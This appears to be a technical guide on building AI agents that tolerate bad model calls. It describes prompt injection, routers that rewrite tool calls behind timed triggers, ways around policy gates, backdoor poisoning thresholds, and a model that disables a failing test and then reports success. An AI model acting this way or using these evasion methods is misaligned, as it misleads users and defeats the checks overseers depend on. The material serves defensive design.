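# Designing AI agents that withstand a compromised or misbehaving model call

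## Multi-step agents, model calls and the ways a call can be wrong

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by sending requests to a language model and carrying out the actions in its replies. A language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the program can run for the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or executing a command. One task may take dozens or hundreds of requests, and some of the replies may be wrong. To withstand wrong replies, an agent needs a program around the model that limits the damage a few of them can do.

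Engineers were building working systems from noisy sensors and faulty software long before language models existed. Samani and Atkeson (2026) argue in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that the classical methods also apply to language models. Errors can do more harm when an agent acts on them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent working in a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is difficult to reverse.

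### The agent loop

The orchestrator is the program code around the model. It builds the prompt (the text sent to the model), receives the reply, which is only text, and runs any tool the reply requests. A model call is one prompt together with the reply that the agent then acts on. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) divides the work in the same way. The model proposes actions, and the surrounding architecture validates, bounds, executes and records them.

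*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The orchestrator assembles a first prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the orchestrator runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool request.

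In Codex, each request carries the conversation so far, with the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. A false statement in the fifth reply is therefore still in the prompt for the sixth and seventh calls, presented in the same way as the true statements around it. Tool outputs are also appended to the prompt, and Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents typically insert them without explicitly marking how far to trust them.

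A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so when a long run nears the limit, the orchestrator replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation for building agents on Claude that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step. If a model call writes the summary, as in an early version of Codex, one bad reply can replace most of the record of the run.

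A developer can also intervene in the loop after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. Anthropic's software lets the developer add ordinary code at that point to block the request, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output.

### An example agent with 40 calls

A coding agent might need 40 model calls to fix a bug in a shop's billing program. That number is ordinary, since Anthropic's documentation mentions complex tasks that chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds. Most of the 40 calls would read source files, edit a private copy of the code or run the tests. If one of those goes wrong, the orchestrator can restore the private copy.

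Two of the calls issue actions that are hard to undo. Call 18 installs a package of other people's code from a public collection, and that code may run on the machine during installation. Call 39 pushes the fix to the main branch, the shared version of the program that colleagues and automatic release systems copy. Call 40 only writes the closing message to the user.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has an independent 0.001 probability of being altered. The probability that all 40 replies are intact is 0.999^40, or about 0.961, so about 3.9% of runs contain at least one altered reply. With 300 calls, the share rises to about 26%. If the alterations are not independent, the share for 40 calls still cannot exceed 40 × 0.001, or 4%, but altered replies may cluster in the same runs. This is a problem for any design that relies on most replies being good.

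An alteration hits call 18 or call 39 directly in only about 0.2% of runs, but this understates the risk because an altered reply can also affect later calls. A reply at a random position stays in the prompt for 19.5 later calls on average, and 39 of the 40 positions come at or before the push. For example, a false claim in call 7 about what a function does may cause call 39 to push a harmful change.

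### Three causes of a bad call

A bad call is a model call whose reply is wrong. The cause may be chance, an attacker or the model's own misbehaviour.

A model call can go wrong by chance for reasons other than a hard question. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) records rejected requests, truncated prompts and unintended tool calls among the everyday faults between an agent and its model provider. Hardware can also contribute. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studies random two-bit faults in a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output.

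An attacker who controls a server between the model and the orchestrator can rewrite the model's reply in transit. Without that access, an attacker can often still make the model itself produce a bad reply by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

A model call misbehaves when the reply works against the user's purpose even though nobody has tampered with the run. For example, the model might disable a failing test and then report that all tests pass. Chu's survey classes this as reward hacking, where a model meets the measure of success without doing the task. The line between misbehaviour and attack is blurred, because someone who corrupts a model's training can leave a dormant trigger in the weights. Chu notes that the trigger may activate only after thousands of sessions, or never during evaluation.

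Designers need to distinguish the causes of a bad call because the remedies differ. Retrying the call may fix a chance error. It won't fix an error caused by a poisoned file, because the retry includes the same file, and it may do little if the model tends to cheat on that type of task.

### Stopping, random and Byzantine faults

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers also classify faults by how the failed component behaves, and they have standard terms for what follows. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as incorrect service. One component's failure is a fault for the next component. In the example agent, the altered reply in call 7 is the fault, the false sentence now in the prompt is the error,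 and the harmful push is the failure. Many errors never lead to a failure because the system overwrites them or never uses them, and much of the design work is making this happen more often.

The mildest kind is the stopping fault. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes processors that halt instead of doing something wrong, and whose halting other processors can detect. A model provider that returns an error message instead of a reply comes close to this, and the orchestrator can try again. In a random error, the component keeps running and produces wrong output that nobody chose. In a Byzantine fault, the component may do anything, including sending different messages to different parties. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes an army's generals trying to agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting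 messages.

The number of copies a system needs depends on the kind of fault its designer assumes. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, calls a system *t* fault-tolerant if it meets its specification provided that no more than *t* components become faulty during some period. If faulty components can only stop, *t* + 1 copies are enough, since any answer that arrives is correct. If they can do anything, a majority vote needs 2*t* + 1 copies, so that *t* + 1 good answers outnumber *t* bad ones. Still more copies are needed when the copies must agree among themselves, a problem known as Byzantine agreement.

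*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong model answers as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial. This label can mislead, because a crashed component in the classical sense gives no answer, whereas a model that names the wrong package gives one, and the agent may install that package. Schneider thought that most applications could safely assume stopping faults. Agent designers can rarely assume this, because a language model typically fails by giving a fluent wrong answer. The fault assumption (the stated list of which components may fail, in what way and how many at once) therefore has to describe behaviour as well as motive.

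### Why a chosen fault is harder to survive

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare security work to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with Murphy's computer, which fails only by bad luck.

An average error rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker can choose when to alter a reply. Over 1,000 runs, the example agent makes 40,000 model calls, and an alteration rate of 0.001 changes about 40 replies. If the alterations fall at random, about two of them affect the calls that install the package or push the code. An attacker who alters 40 replies can choose all 40 from those calls, 20 times as many for the same overall error rate.

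The attacker also chooses the content. Random damage to a package name will most likely produce a name that does not exist, and the installation fails. An attacker will supply the name of a real package that contains hostile code. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. Random damage would hardly ever have produced a valid account number while leaving the PIN intact, so a test with randomly damaged cards could easily have missed the flaw.

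An adversary also tries again and again, as Schneier (2001) stresses in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. An attacker who finds a weakness may trigger it in every run, even if random errors would trigger it only once in a million runs.

### Replicas, voters, checkers and monitors

A replica is one of several calls that do the same job so that the orchestrator can compare their replies. The voter is the component that compares them and then picks one or stops. In the example agent, the orchestrator might make call 18 three times and install a package only if at least two replies name it. The voter here can be a few lines of ordinary code. If the voter is a language model, its verdict comes from one more model call that may be bad.

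A checker accepts or rejects a single reply without comparing it to another. It may be a test, a proof tool, a program or another model. A monitor watches calls and actions while the agent runs and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. It can detect patterns that no single reply reveals, such as the agent repeatedly opening files unrelated to the bug.

Replicas help only to the extent that they fail independently. When several fail on the same input or from the same cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose the project's instructions for developers contain a planted line recommending a hostile package. All three replicas read that line and may all name the package, in which case the vote is unanimous. According to Avižienis and colleagues, one of the basic ways fault tolerance falls short is that common-mode failures occur in a design that assumes independent failures. N-version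 programming, in which several teams or models write the same program separately and all the versions vote, is meant to make such failures rarer.

### Hiding a fault, detecting it and limiting its damage

Designs for fault tolerance often conflate three goals that can succeed or fail separately: hiding a fault, detecting it, and limiting its damage. In the installation call, if one of three replicas names a wrong package and the voter goes with the other two, the vote hides the fault and the run continues normally. With only two replicas, the orchestrator can detect a fault when they disagree, but it can't hide the fault because it doesn't know which reply to trust. An orchestrator that installs only packages from an approved list may neither hide nor detect a wrong choice, but it limits the damage to an unnecessary or unsuitable package from that list.

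Avižienis and colleagues warn that hiding errors, which they call masking, can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spare copies. If one of the three replicas is permanently broken, the vote still comes out right and nobody notices, until a second bad reply leaves the good one without a majority. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with detection. In an agent, detection can be as simple as having the voter log every disagreement.

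Detection protects nothing if it comes too late. If an alarm is raised ten minutes after call 39, the harmful code may already be in colleagues' copies. Detectors also miss real faults and raise false alarms. The orchestrator needs a rule for when a check fails or cannot finish. For actions that are hard to undo, the cautious rule is to fail closed, which means refusing the action, even though some sound fixes will then have to wait for a person.

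Limiting damage requires the least from the other components, since a limit can hold even when nobody notices the bad call. Samani and Atkeson make the related point that an independently verified mechanism can keep the system from executing errors that matter even when they are rare, whereas adjusting reliance on the model according to its estimated reliability can only bound the risk.

### The order of the design decisions

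The fault assumption comes first. It states which calls can go bad, who could alter them and how many can go bad at once, and without it "tolerates a bad call" has no definite meaning. Limits on what each call can do come next, because they work against all three causes and reduce the number of calls that need more elaborate defenses.

For the calls that remain dangerous, the designer can consider running several replicas of each call and voting on their replies. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often the replicas would fail together, so the designer needs evidence about shared mistakes before choosing how many to run. Only some designs need the replicas to agree among themselves. Where a test or a proof can settle whether a reply is right, a checker may be enough and require fewer calls.

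After dealing with the individual calls, the designer decides how to arrange the steps so that a later one can correct an earlier one, what to monitor during the run, and how to restore a sound state after an alarm. Finally, the designer injects faults and adds up the extra calls, the delay and the false alarms. If the total is too high, the designer has to go back to the fault assumption and decide which faults to leave uncovered.

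## Deciding which calls could be altered, and by whom

To write a fault assumption, a designer traces a model call from the prompt to the action and lists every place where somebody could change the model's input or its reply. For each place, the designer notes who controls it, how many replicas of a call it affects, and whether an attacker there can choose when to act. A change that affects every replica can cause a common-mode failure, and an attacker who can choose when to act will choose a call such as the package installation.

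The table shows which of the example agent's calls could be altered, and by whom. The entries apply when all calls go through one router (a service that forwards requests to model providers) to one provider running one model, and the agent keeps a file of notes from one run to the next. The third column shows the case where the orchestrator makes call 18, which picks the package to install, three times.

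| Place | Who controls it | Replicas of call 18 it touches | Can an attacker there choose the moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer, and anyone who slipped examples into its training data | All three | Yes, by putting a trigger into text the agent will read |
| Provider | The company that runs the model, and anyone who has broken into its servers | All three | Yes, it sees every prompt |
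| Router | The router's operator, and the operators of any routers behind it | All three | Yes, it sees every prompt and reply |
| Prompt content, such as the project's files | Anyone who can edit the project | All three | Only roughly, by writing text that applies to one kind of step |
| Tool output, such as web pages | Whoever writes the page or runs the tool | All three, if the tool ran before call 18 | Often, since a server can answer each visit differently |
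| Memory, here the notes file | Anyone who influenced an earlier run | All three | Only roughly, since the text waits until a run needs it |

The assumption that at most one replica in three is bad holds for little besides chance errors, at least for an agent built this way. The designer can improve the first three rows by sending the replicas to different models, providers and routers, although some attacks work on several models. The other three rows mostly stay the same, because replicas that answer the same question have to read the same material.

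An attacker may plant something long before it takes effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 284 attacks on agents from 98 sources and describes this delay as a recurring property. A hostile sentence added to the notes file on Monday may do nothing until a run on Thursday needs a package. Chu found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger, so passing the usual benchmarks provides little evidence about the risks in the memory and weights rows.

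Chu also argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, a signature on the provider's replies would reveal that a router had altered them but would not detect a poisoned web page. There is little evidence about which defense works in which row. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it, but researchers had tested the safeguard on that attack in only 278 of them.

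A first version of the assumption for the example agent could read: "At most one of three replicas is wrong by chance. The router may read and rewrite any reply at any time. Strangers may write any web page or package description that the agent reads. The provider, the weights, the project's files, the notes file and the machine that runs the orchestrator are sound." Colleagues should dispute the last sentence first, because the design does not defend against the failure or compromise of anything it lists.

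### What 428 routers did to an agent's replies

Developers use routers to reach many models with one account, switch providers when one is down, save money, or get models that are hard to buy where they live. They enter the router's address in place of the provider's. The agent's encrypted connection then ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider and holds every prompt and reply as plain text. Routers also resell each other's services, so a request may pass through several routers when the developer chose only the first.

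Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how they tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on an isolated machine, using tasks that led to ordinary shell commands, package installations and file edits. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for network connections, file changes and unexpected processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had replaced a command or package with one an attacker controlled.

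Nine routers met that definition, one paid and eight free. Seventeen of all the free routers tested led to later use of Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers planted in the traffic as bait, and one router drained a planted Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

Two of the nine used triggers to hide the injection. One injected nothing for the first 50 requests. If it counted requests by account, the example agent's first run of 40 calls would show no injection, and injection could start at call 11 of the second run, before the package installation. The other injected code only into Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking a person first. A short trial with a person approving each command would have missed both. Nine is a minimum, because other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off.

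The share of hostile routers elsewhere may be quite different. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for much of the free group, and the study left out enterprise services. Only one of the 28 paid routers was hostile, so even if those 28 were a random sample, the true rate among paid routers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

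Sending each replica through a different router makes the vote harder to corrupt but puts the secrets in the prompt at greater risk. The figures allow a rough estimate of both effects. If a designer picks routers at random from the 400 free ones, a single router has a 2% chance of injecting code, while the chance that at least two of three do so is about 0.12%. However, the chance that at least one router misuses credentials rises from about 4% with one router to 12% with three, because all three read the traffic.

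An honest router can expose its customers to the same risks as a hostile one. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected routers as decoys, and other operators began sending their own customers' traffic through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, and 401 of those sessions were running commands without asking for approval. Self-hosting a router does not remove the risk. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a router that many teams host themselves. The code had access to every request and reply on the affected systems.

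### Three defenses the client can run

Liu and colleagues also built a hostile router and connected four agent programs to it, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a reply had been changed in transit. The altered tool calls arrived in valid form 100% of the time when the router rewrote a command and 99.6% of the time when it swapped a package name. The researchers measured whether the calls arrived, not whether they were executed, so a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped the action.

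They then tested three defenses that need no help from the provider, using commands their own scripts had generated. The strongest was a fail-closed policy gate, which blocks any shell command that downloads from a site or installs a package not on the approved list for each. The gate stopped all 500 rewritten commands and all 500 swapped packages, and it wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. All the false alarms were downloads from legitimate mirror sites, which a developer can add to the approved list.

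An attacker who knows about the gate can get past it. When the researchers placed the hostile code on an approved site, or in a local script that a harmless-looking command would later run, the gate missed every sample. Crosley also notes that the paper in one place describes the gate as checking only sites. Such a gate would miss it if someone swapped the package "requests" for "reqeusts", since both come from the same approved collection.

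A gate that crashes can also fail open. Crosley points out that Claude Code treats the gate's timeout, and most of its error codes, as no objection. In a session without permission prompts, the command then runs. The developer has to write the gate so that it refuses whatever it cannot parse, and check that the gate ran.

The second defense, anomaly screening, scores each tool call on visible signs of trouble, such as risky shell patterns or random-looking arguments. It flagged 89% of the plainly rewritten commands but only 50% of the swapped packages and 51% of the injections that waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands, which would mean an average of two or three false alarms in a run with 40 such calls. When limited to 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. A misspelled package name doesn't look anomalous,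 so this defense is weakest against package swaps, which are the risk at call 18.

The third is an append-only log of each request, the reply, the router's address and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the raw reply. It prevents nothing, but after an incident it shows which runs passed through a bad router. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so the example agent would add about 50 kilobytes to the log per run.

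The gate with a package list is clearly worth having for call 18. It helps much less with call 39, because a push to the main branch goes to an approved destination regardless of what the code contains.

### Showing that the model produced the reply

None of these defenses proves that the reply is what the model produced. A signature would do so most directly. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign each reply with a secret key, much as mail servers sign email. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the reply ended, and a random number that the client sends with the request so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The agent would check the signature before running the tool.

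A valid signature would show that the provider sent exactly this tool call, but not which model the provider ran. Signing takes little computation, but the provider has to offer it. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did, and Crosley was still waiting for one when he revised his account in October. Signatures also can't protect secrets in the request, because the router has already read them.

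The proposed fields leave two more gaps. First, they do not include the prompt, so a router could rewrite the request, pass along the client's random number and return a properly signed reply to a different question. Including a fingerprint of the prompt in the signature would close that gap. Second, language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If the model names a bad package in 1% of its replies, a router that sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply with a genuine signature, which it can then forward. To prevent this, the provider would have to reject any random number it had already seen.

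Attested hardware can provide stronger evidence of where a reply came from. Some processors hold a secret key from their manufacturer and use it to sign a record of the program they have loaded. If a provider ran the model on such a processor and the processor signed the replies, the client could verify that a particular program with particular weights had written the text, even if it distrusted the provider's staff. The client would have to trust the chip's maker instead, and the provider would need suitable machines and have to disclose enough about its software for the client to recognize the record. A router could still send the same request repeatedly and choose which genuine reply to return.

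A third approach is to rerun the call on a trusted machine and compare the outputs. Simple comparison fails even with random sampling turned off, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions, which varies with the server's load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

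In Token-DiFR, the sampler and the checker use the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. For every possible next token *i*, the model computes a score *ℓᵢ*. The sampler adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a temperature setting *T*, and picks the token with the largest total *zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T·gᵢ*. The checker runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model, computes the same totals, and subtracts the received token's total from the largest one. The difference is zero if the received token matches the checker's pick, small if rounding changed which of two nearly equal totals was larger, and large if the stated process would hardly ever have picked that token. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on honest machines.

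In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full-precision model from a cheaper version whose weights had been rounded to four bits. It adds no overhead for the provider, and checking takes less compute than generating because the checker can process all the tokens at once. But the checker needs a copy of the model, so an ordinary customer of a closed model can't use the method.

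Averaging is also better at detecting a wrong model than a single wrong word. A router that swaps one package name might change three tokens in a 300-token reply, while rounding alone could cause up to six mismatches in an unaltered reply. To catch the swap, the checker has to look at the size of the largest differences. Karvonen and colleagues describe alternative scores that give rare large deviations more weight.

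*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its choice of words. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte proof. A checker with the same model recomputes the values and compares them within a tolerance. In the paper's own experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold misses small deviations such as rounded weights.

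Their more basic objection is that TOPLOC avoids the problem of random sampling by not checking the sampling. A dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the model over that text, and send a valid proof. An ordinary router could do this with a model whose weights are public, but not with a closed model, because it has no copy to run.

Cryptography can in principle replace the second run with a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, but it is too slow to be practical. One system that Ong and colleagues discuss takes 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it for each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. For a reply of 2,000 tokens, generating the proofs would take about 23 days and validating them more than 18.

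Checking only some of the calls takes less computation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers that the project did not trust, used TOPLOC and suggests checking random samples, so that a provider never knows which work will be checked. This deters a provider that wants to keep its payment, but it protects an agent less well. If 5% of calls are checked at random, an attacker who alters 40 replies has an 87% chance of being caught at least once, but the first altered reply has a 95% chance of getting through. Calls 18 and 39 also make up 5% of the example agent's calls, so with the same number of checks the orchestrator could check both in every run, before it acts on them.

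Statistical tests need no signature, seed or proof from the provider. The tester sends many prompts and checks whether the replies, taken together, look like those of the advertised model. One test that Karvonen and colleagues describe draws a single reply from the provider for each prompt and typically 100 from a trusted copy. The test needs this many replies because sampling is random, so one reply gives little information about the distribution it came from.

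A provider can also try to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute a cheaper model for a random part of the traffic, or that recognize test prompts and serve the real model only for those. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes such mixed traffic in a benchmark of 16 models and tries to estimate the share of substituted replies. Even with a perfect estimate of that share, the orchestrator would not know whether to trust a particular reply.

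For a closed model without signed replies, the practical choice is to drop the router and connect to the provider directly. This removes one party that could alter the call, which none of the checks can do.

### Genuine replies from a backdoored model

A reply can pass all these checks and still do harm, because the fault may be in the model's weights. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The agents worked normally on shop-assistant and web-browsing tasks, but sent private information to an attacker's server when they read the trigger.

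Among the shop assistant's 4,000 training samples, 100 poisoned ones were enough to produce the harmful action in 97% of tests. Eighty produced it in about 1%, and 40 had no effect. The attacker could also poison the training data without access to it, by hiding instructions on web pages. Developers often have a strong model browse real websites and then train a smaller model on the record. The instructions on some of the pages entered the record, and the smaller model learned to follow them. The rate at which it followed the same instructions rose from 17% to 100% on the shop tasks and from 41% to 92% on the web tasks.

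Further training on clean tasks, with reward only for finishing them, did not remove the backdoor from a poisoned model. The model's task success rate rose from 35% to about 45%, but the backdoor still worked in more than 99% of tests. A developer who measured only task performance would have seen the improvement and missed the backdoor.

Detection also worked poorly. Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, missed nearly all the directly poisoned samples. The best of them caught 69% of the samples from poisoned web pages with no false alarms, but it missed about 370, more than the 225 that had been enough to give the backdoor some effect. A detector that looks for unusual patterns inside the model flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless airline customer service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. According to the paper, this happened because the calibration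 data differed from the tasks the agents faced.

These experiments used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. They still show that good test results cannot justify "the weights are sound" in a fault assumption, so the designer has to rely on knowing who trained the model and where the data came from. Voting among replicas of one model would not help. If a trigger worked 99.7% of the time, as in several of the experiments, and each replica responded independently, all three replicas of call 18 would name the hostile package in about 99% of attempts.

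### The Binance theft and the machine that gives the orders

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In September the attackers posed as an employer and persuaded a Binance engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

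The AI tool was a small part of this. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal calls it the only new element and says that none of the other steps required a model. The case matters for a fault assumption because the attack did not require a wrong reply from the tool's model. A tool that does competent work for whoever is using an engineer's computer will do the same for an intruder. Signatures, attestation and a second run could all have confirmed that its replies were genuine without revealing the intruder.

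The assumption for the example agent has the same weak point, because it depends on the machine that runs the orchestrator being sound. An intruder on that machine could type in a task, edit the notes file or delete the voter. If the designer doesn't trust the machine, the last check before call 39 has to run elsewhere. For example, the server that holds the main branch could require a second person's approval. At Binance, the attackers reached two more developers' systems from the first developer's, so the approver should use a computer that neither the agent nor the first developer's account can control. Segal also lists an overly broad deployment permission among the conventional steps, and no check on a model's replies would have narrowed it.

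## Limiting what any single call can do

In an ordinary agent loop, every call has the same powers, so the example agent can request a push to the main branch in its seventh reply as easily as in its thirty-ninth. The designer can remove most of these powers without knowing which replies will be bad. This applies the security principle of least authority, which gives each component only the permissions its job requires.

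During most steps, the example agent's orchestrator could offer only tools for reading files, editing the private copy and running tests. It would add the installation tool when the run needs a package and the push tool once the tests have passed. It would refuse any other request.

Even a crude limit on which tools an agent can use helps. AgentDojo, a benchmark used in most of the studies below, has 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. In one of its built-in defenses, the model lists the tools a task needs before it reads any of this material, and the rest are then disabled. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that with GPT-4o, this defense reduced successful attacks from 57.7% to 6.8%, but also reduced task success without attacks from 83% to 73%. The defense cannot stop an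 attack that needs only the tools the task needs.

A tool may also give more power than its name suggests. Running the tests executes code that an earlier call may have written, so a hostile call with only the editing and testing tools could write a "test" that sends the developer's passwords to a stranger. The tests must therefore run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without passwords or network access. Fetching a web page is risky too, because the requested address can contain a secret, which the site then receives. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) planted instructions for agents to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool, and the attack succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defense.

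### Planning before reading

With tool limits alone, a planted instruction still reaches the model that chooses the next action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes plan-then-execute, which avoids this by having the model write its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data. The plan then stays fixed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of that email but cannot add a second one.

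Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code sits between them and stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $VAR2. The privileged model can have the code display or pass on $VAR2 but never receives its contents.

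*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) points out that an attacker can redirect an action without changing the plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there.

### CaMeL, step by step

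Their answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an email example. A similar example for the coding agent might start with the request "install the parser that our supplier's guide recommends".

First, the planning model, which receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

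```
page = read_page(supplier_guide)
name = ask_quarantined("Which parser does this recommend?", page)
install(name)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. At the second line it sends the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer in `name`. The planning model can require the answer to have a certain type, such as an email address, and the interpreter can reject anything else.

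The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Because `page` came from the web, it is untrusted, and so is `name`, which depends on it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for `install` might allow a name from an approved list and send any other untrusted name to the user for approval.

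Typed answers limit what a hostile quarantined call can return, but a broad type limits it less. An email address field, for example, still accepts the attacker's address. If the answer must be one of 200 approved packages, it can carry fewer than eight bits of information.

### Task success and token cost

In its published results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks without attacks, and no attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results, so they quote these figures beside their own 83.0% for the undefended model. The gap of nearly 30 points is therefore between two different set-ups. Under attack, completion rates differed little, at 54.5% with CaMeL and 50.0% without. CaMeL's median overhead was 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens.

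Later reruns found larger drawbacks. Across 15 open-weight models, most of them small, Xu and colleagues measured 24.9% task success with CaMeL and 59.4% without a defense, and token use rose from 28,000 to 94,000 per run. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The smaller models often could not write a working program, and one failed to produce any in 68% of its runs. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

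CaMeL reduces task success less for the strongest models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark, in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle data it has not yet seen, which stronger models do better.

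On AgentDojo, a much simpler defense seems to beat CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model delete suspicious text from every tool output, which stopped every attack and kept task success at 74%. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A more basic problem, for an agent that has to survive bad calls, is that if the filtering call is itself bad, the next call receives the hostile text and still has all its permissions.

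### Six patterns with one hostile call

CaMeL is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. They consider only injected text. The last column of the table covers the case where the call that chooses the actions is itself hostile, so its entries follow from the designs rather than from their analysis.

| Pattern | How it works | If a call that reads outside text is hostile | If the call that chooses actions is hostile |
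|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | No call reads the results | Any action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading | False contents in the planned calls | Any sequence of the available tools |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | A false answer about that document | Whatever the combining step can do, or nothing if ordinary code combines the answers |
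| Dual model | The privileged model handles only names of stored values | A false value, such as a wrong address | Any use of the privileged model's tools |
| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | A false value, or a wrong turn at a branch | Any program the policies allow |
| Context minimization | The orchestrator removes the user's text once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | A false answer to the user | Any query the database accepts |

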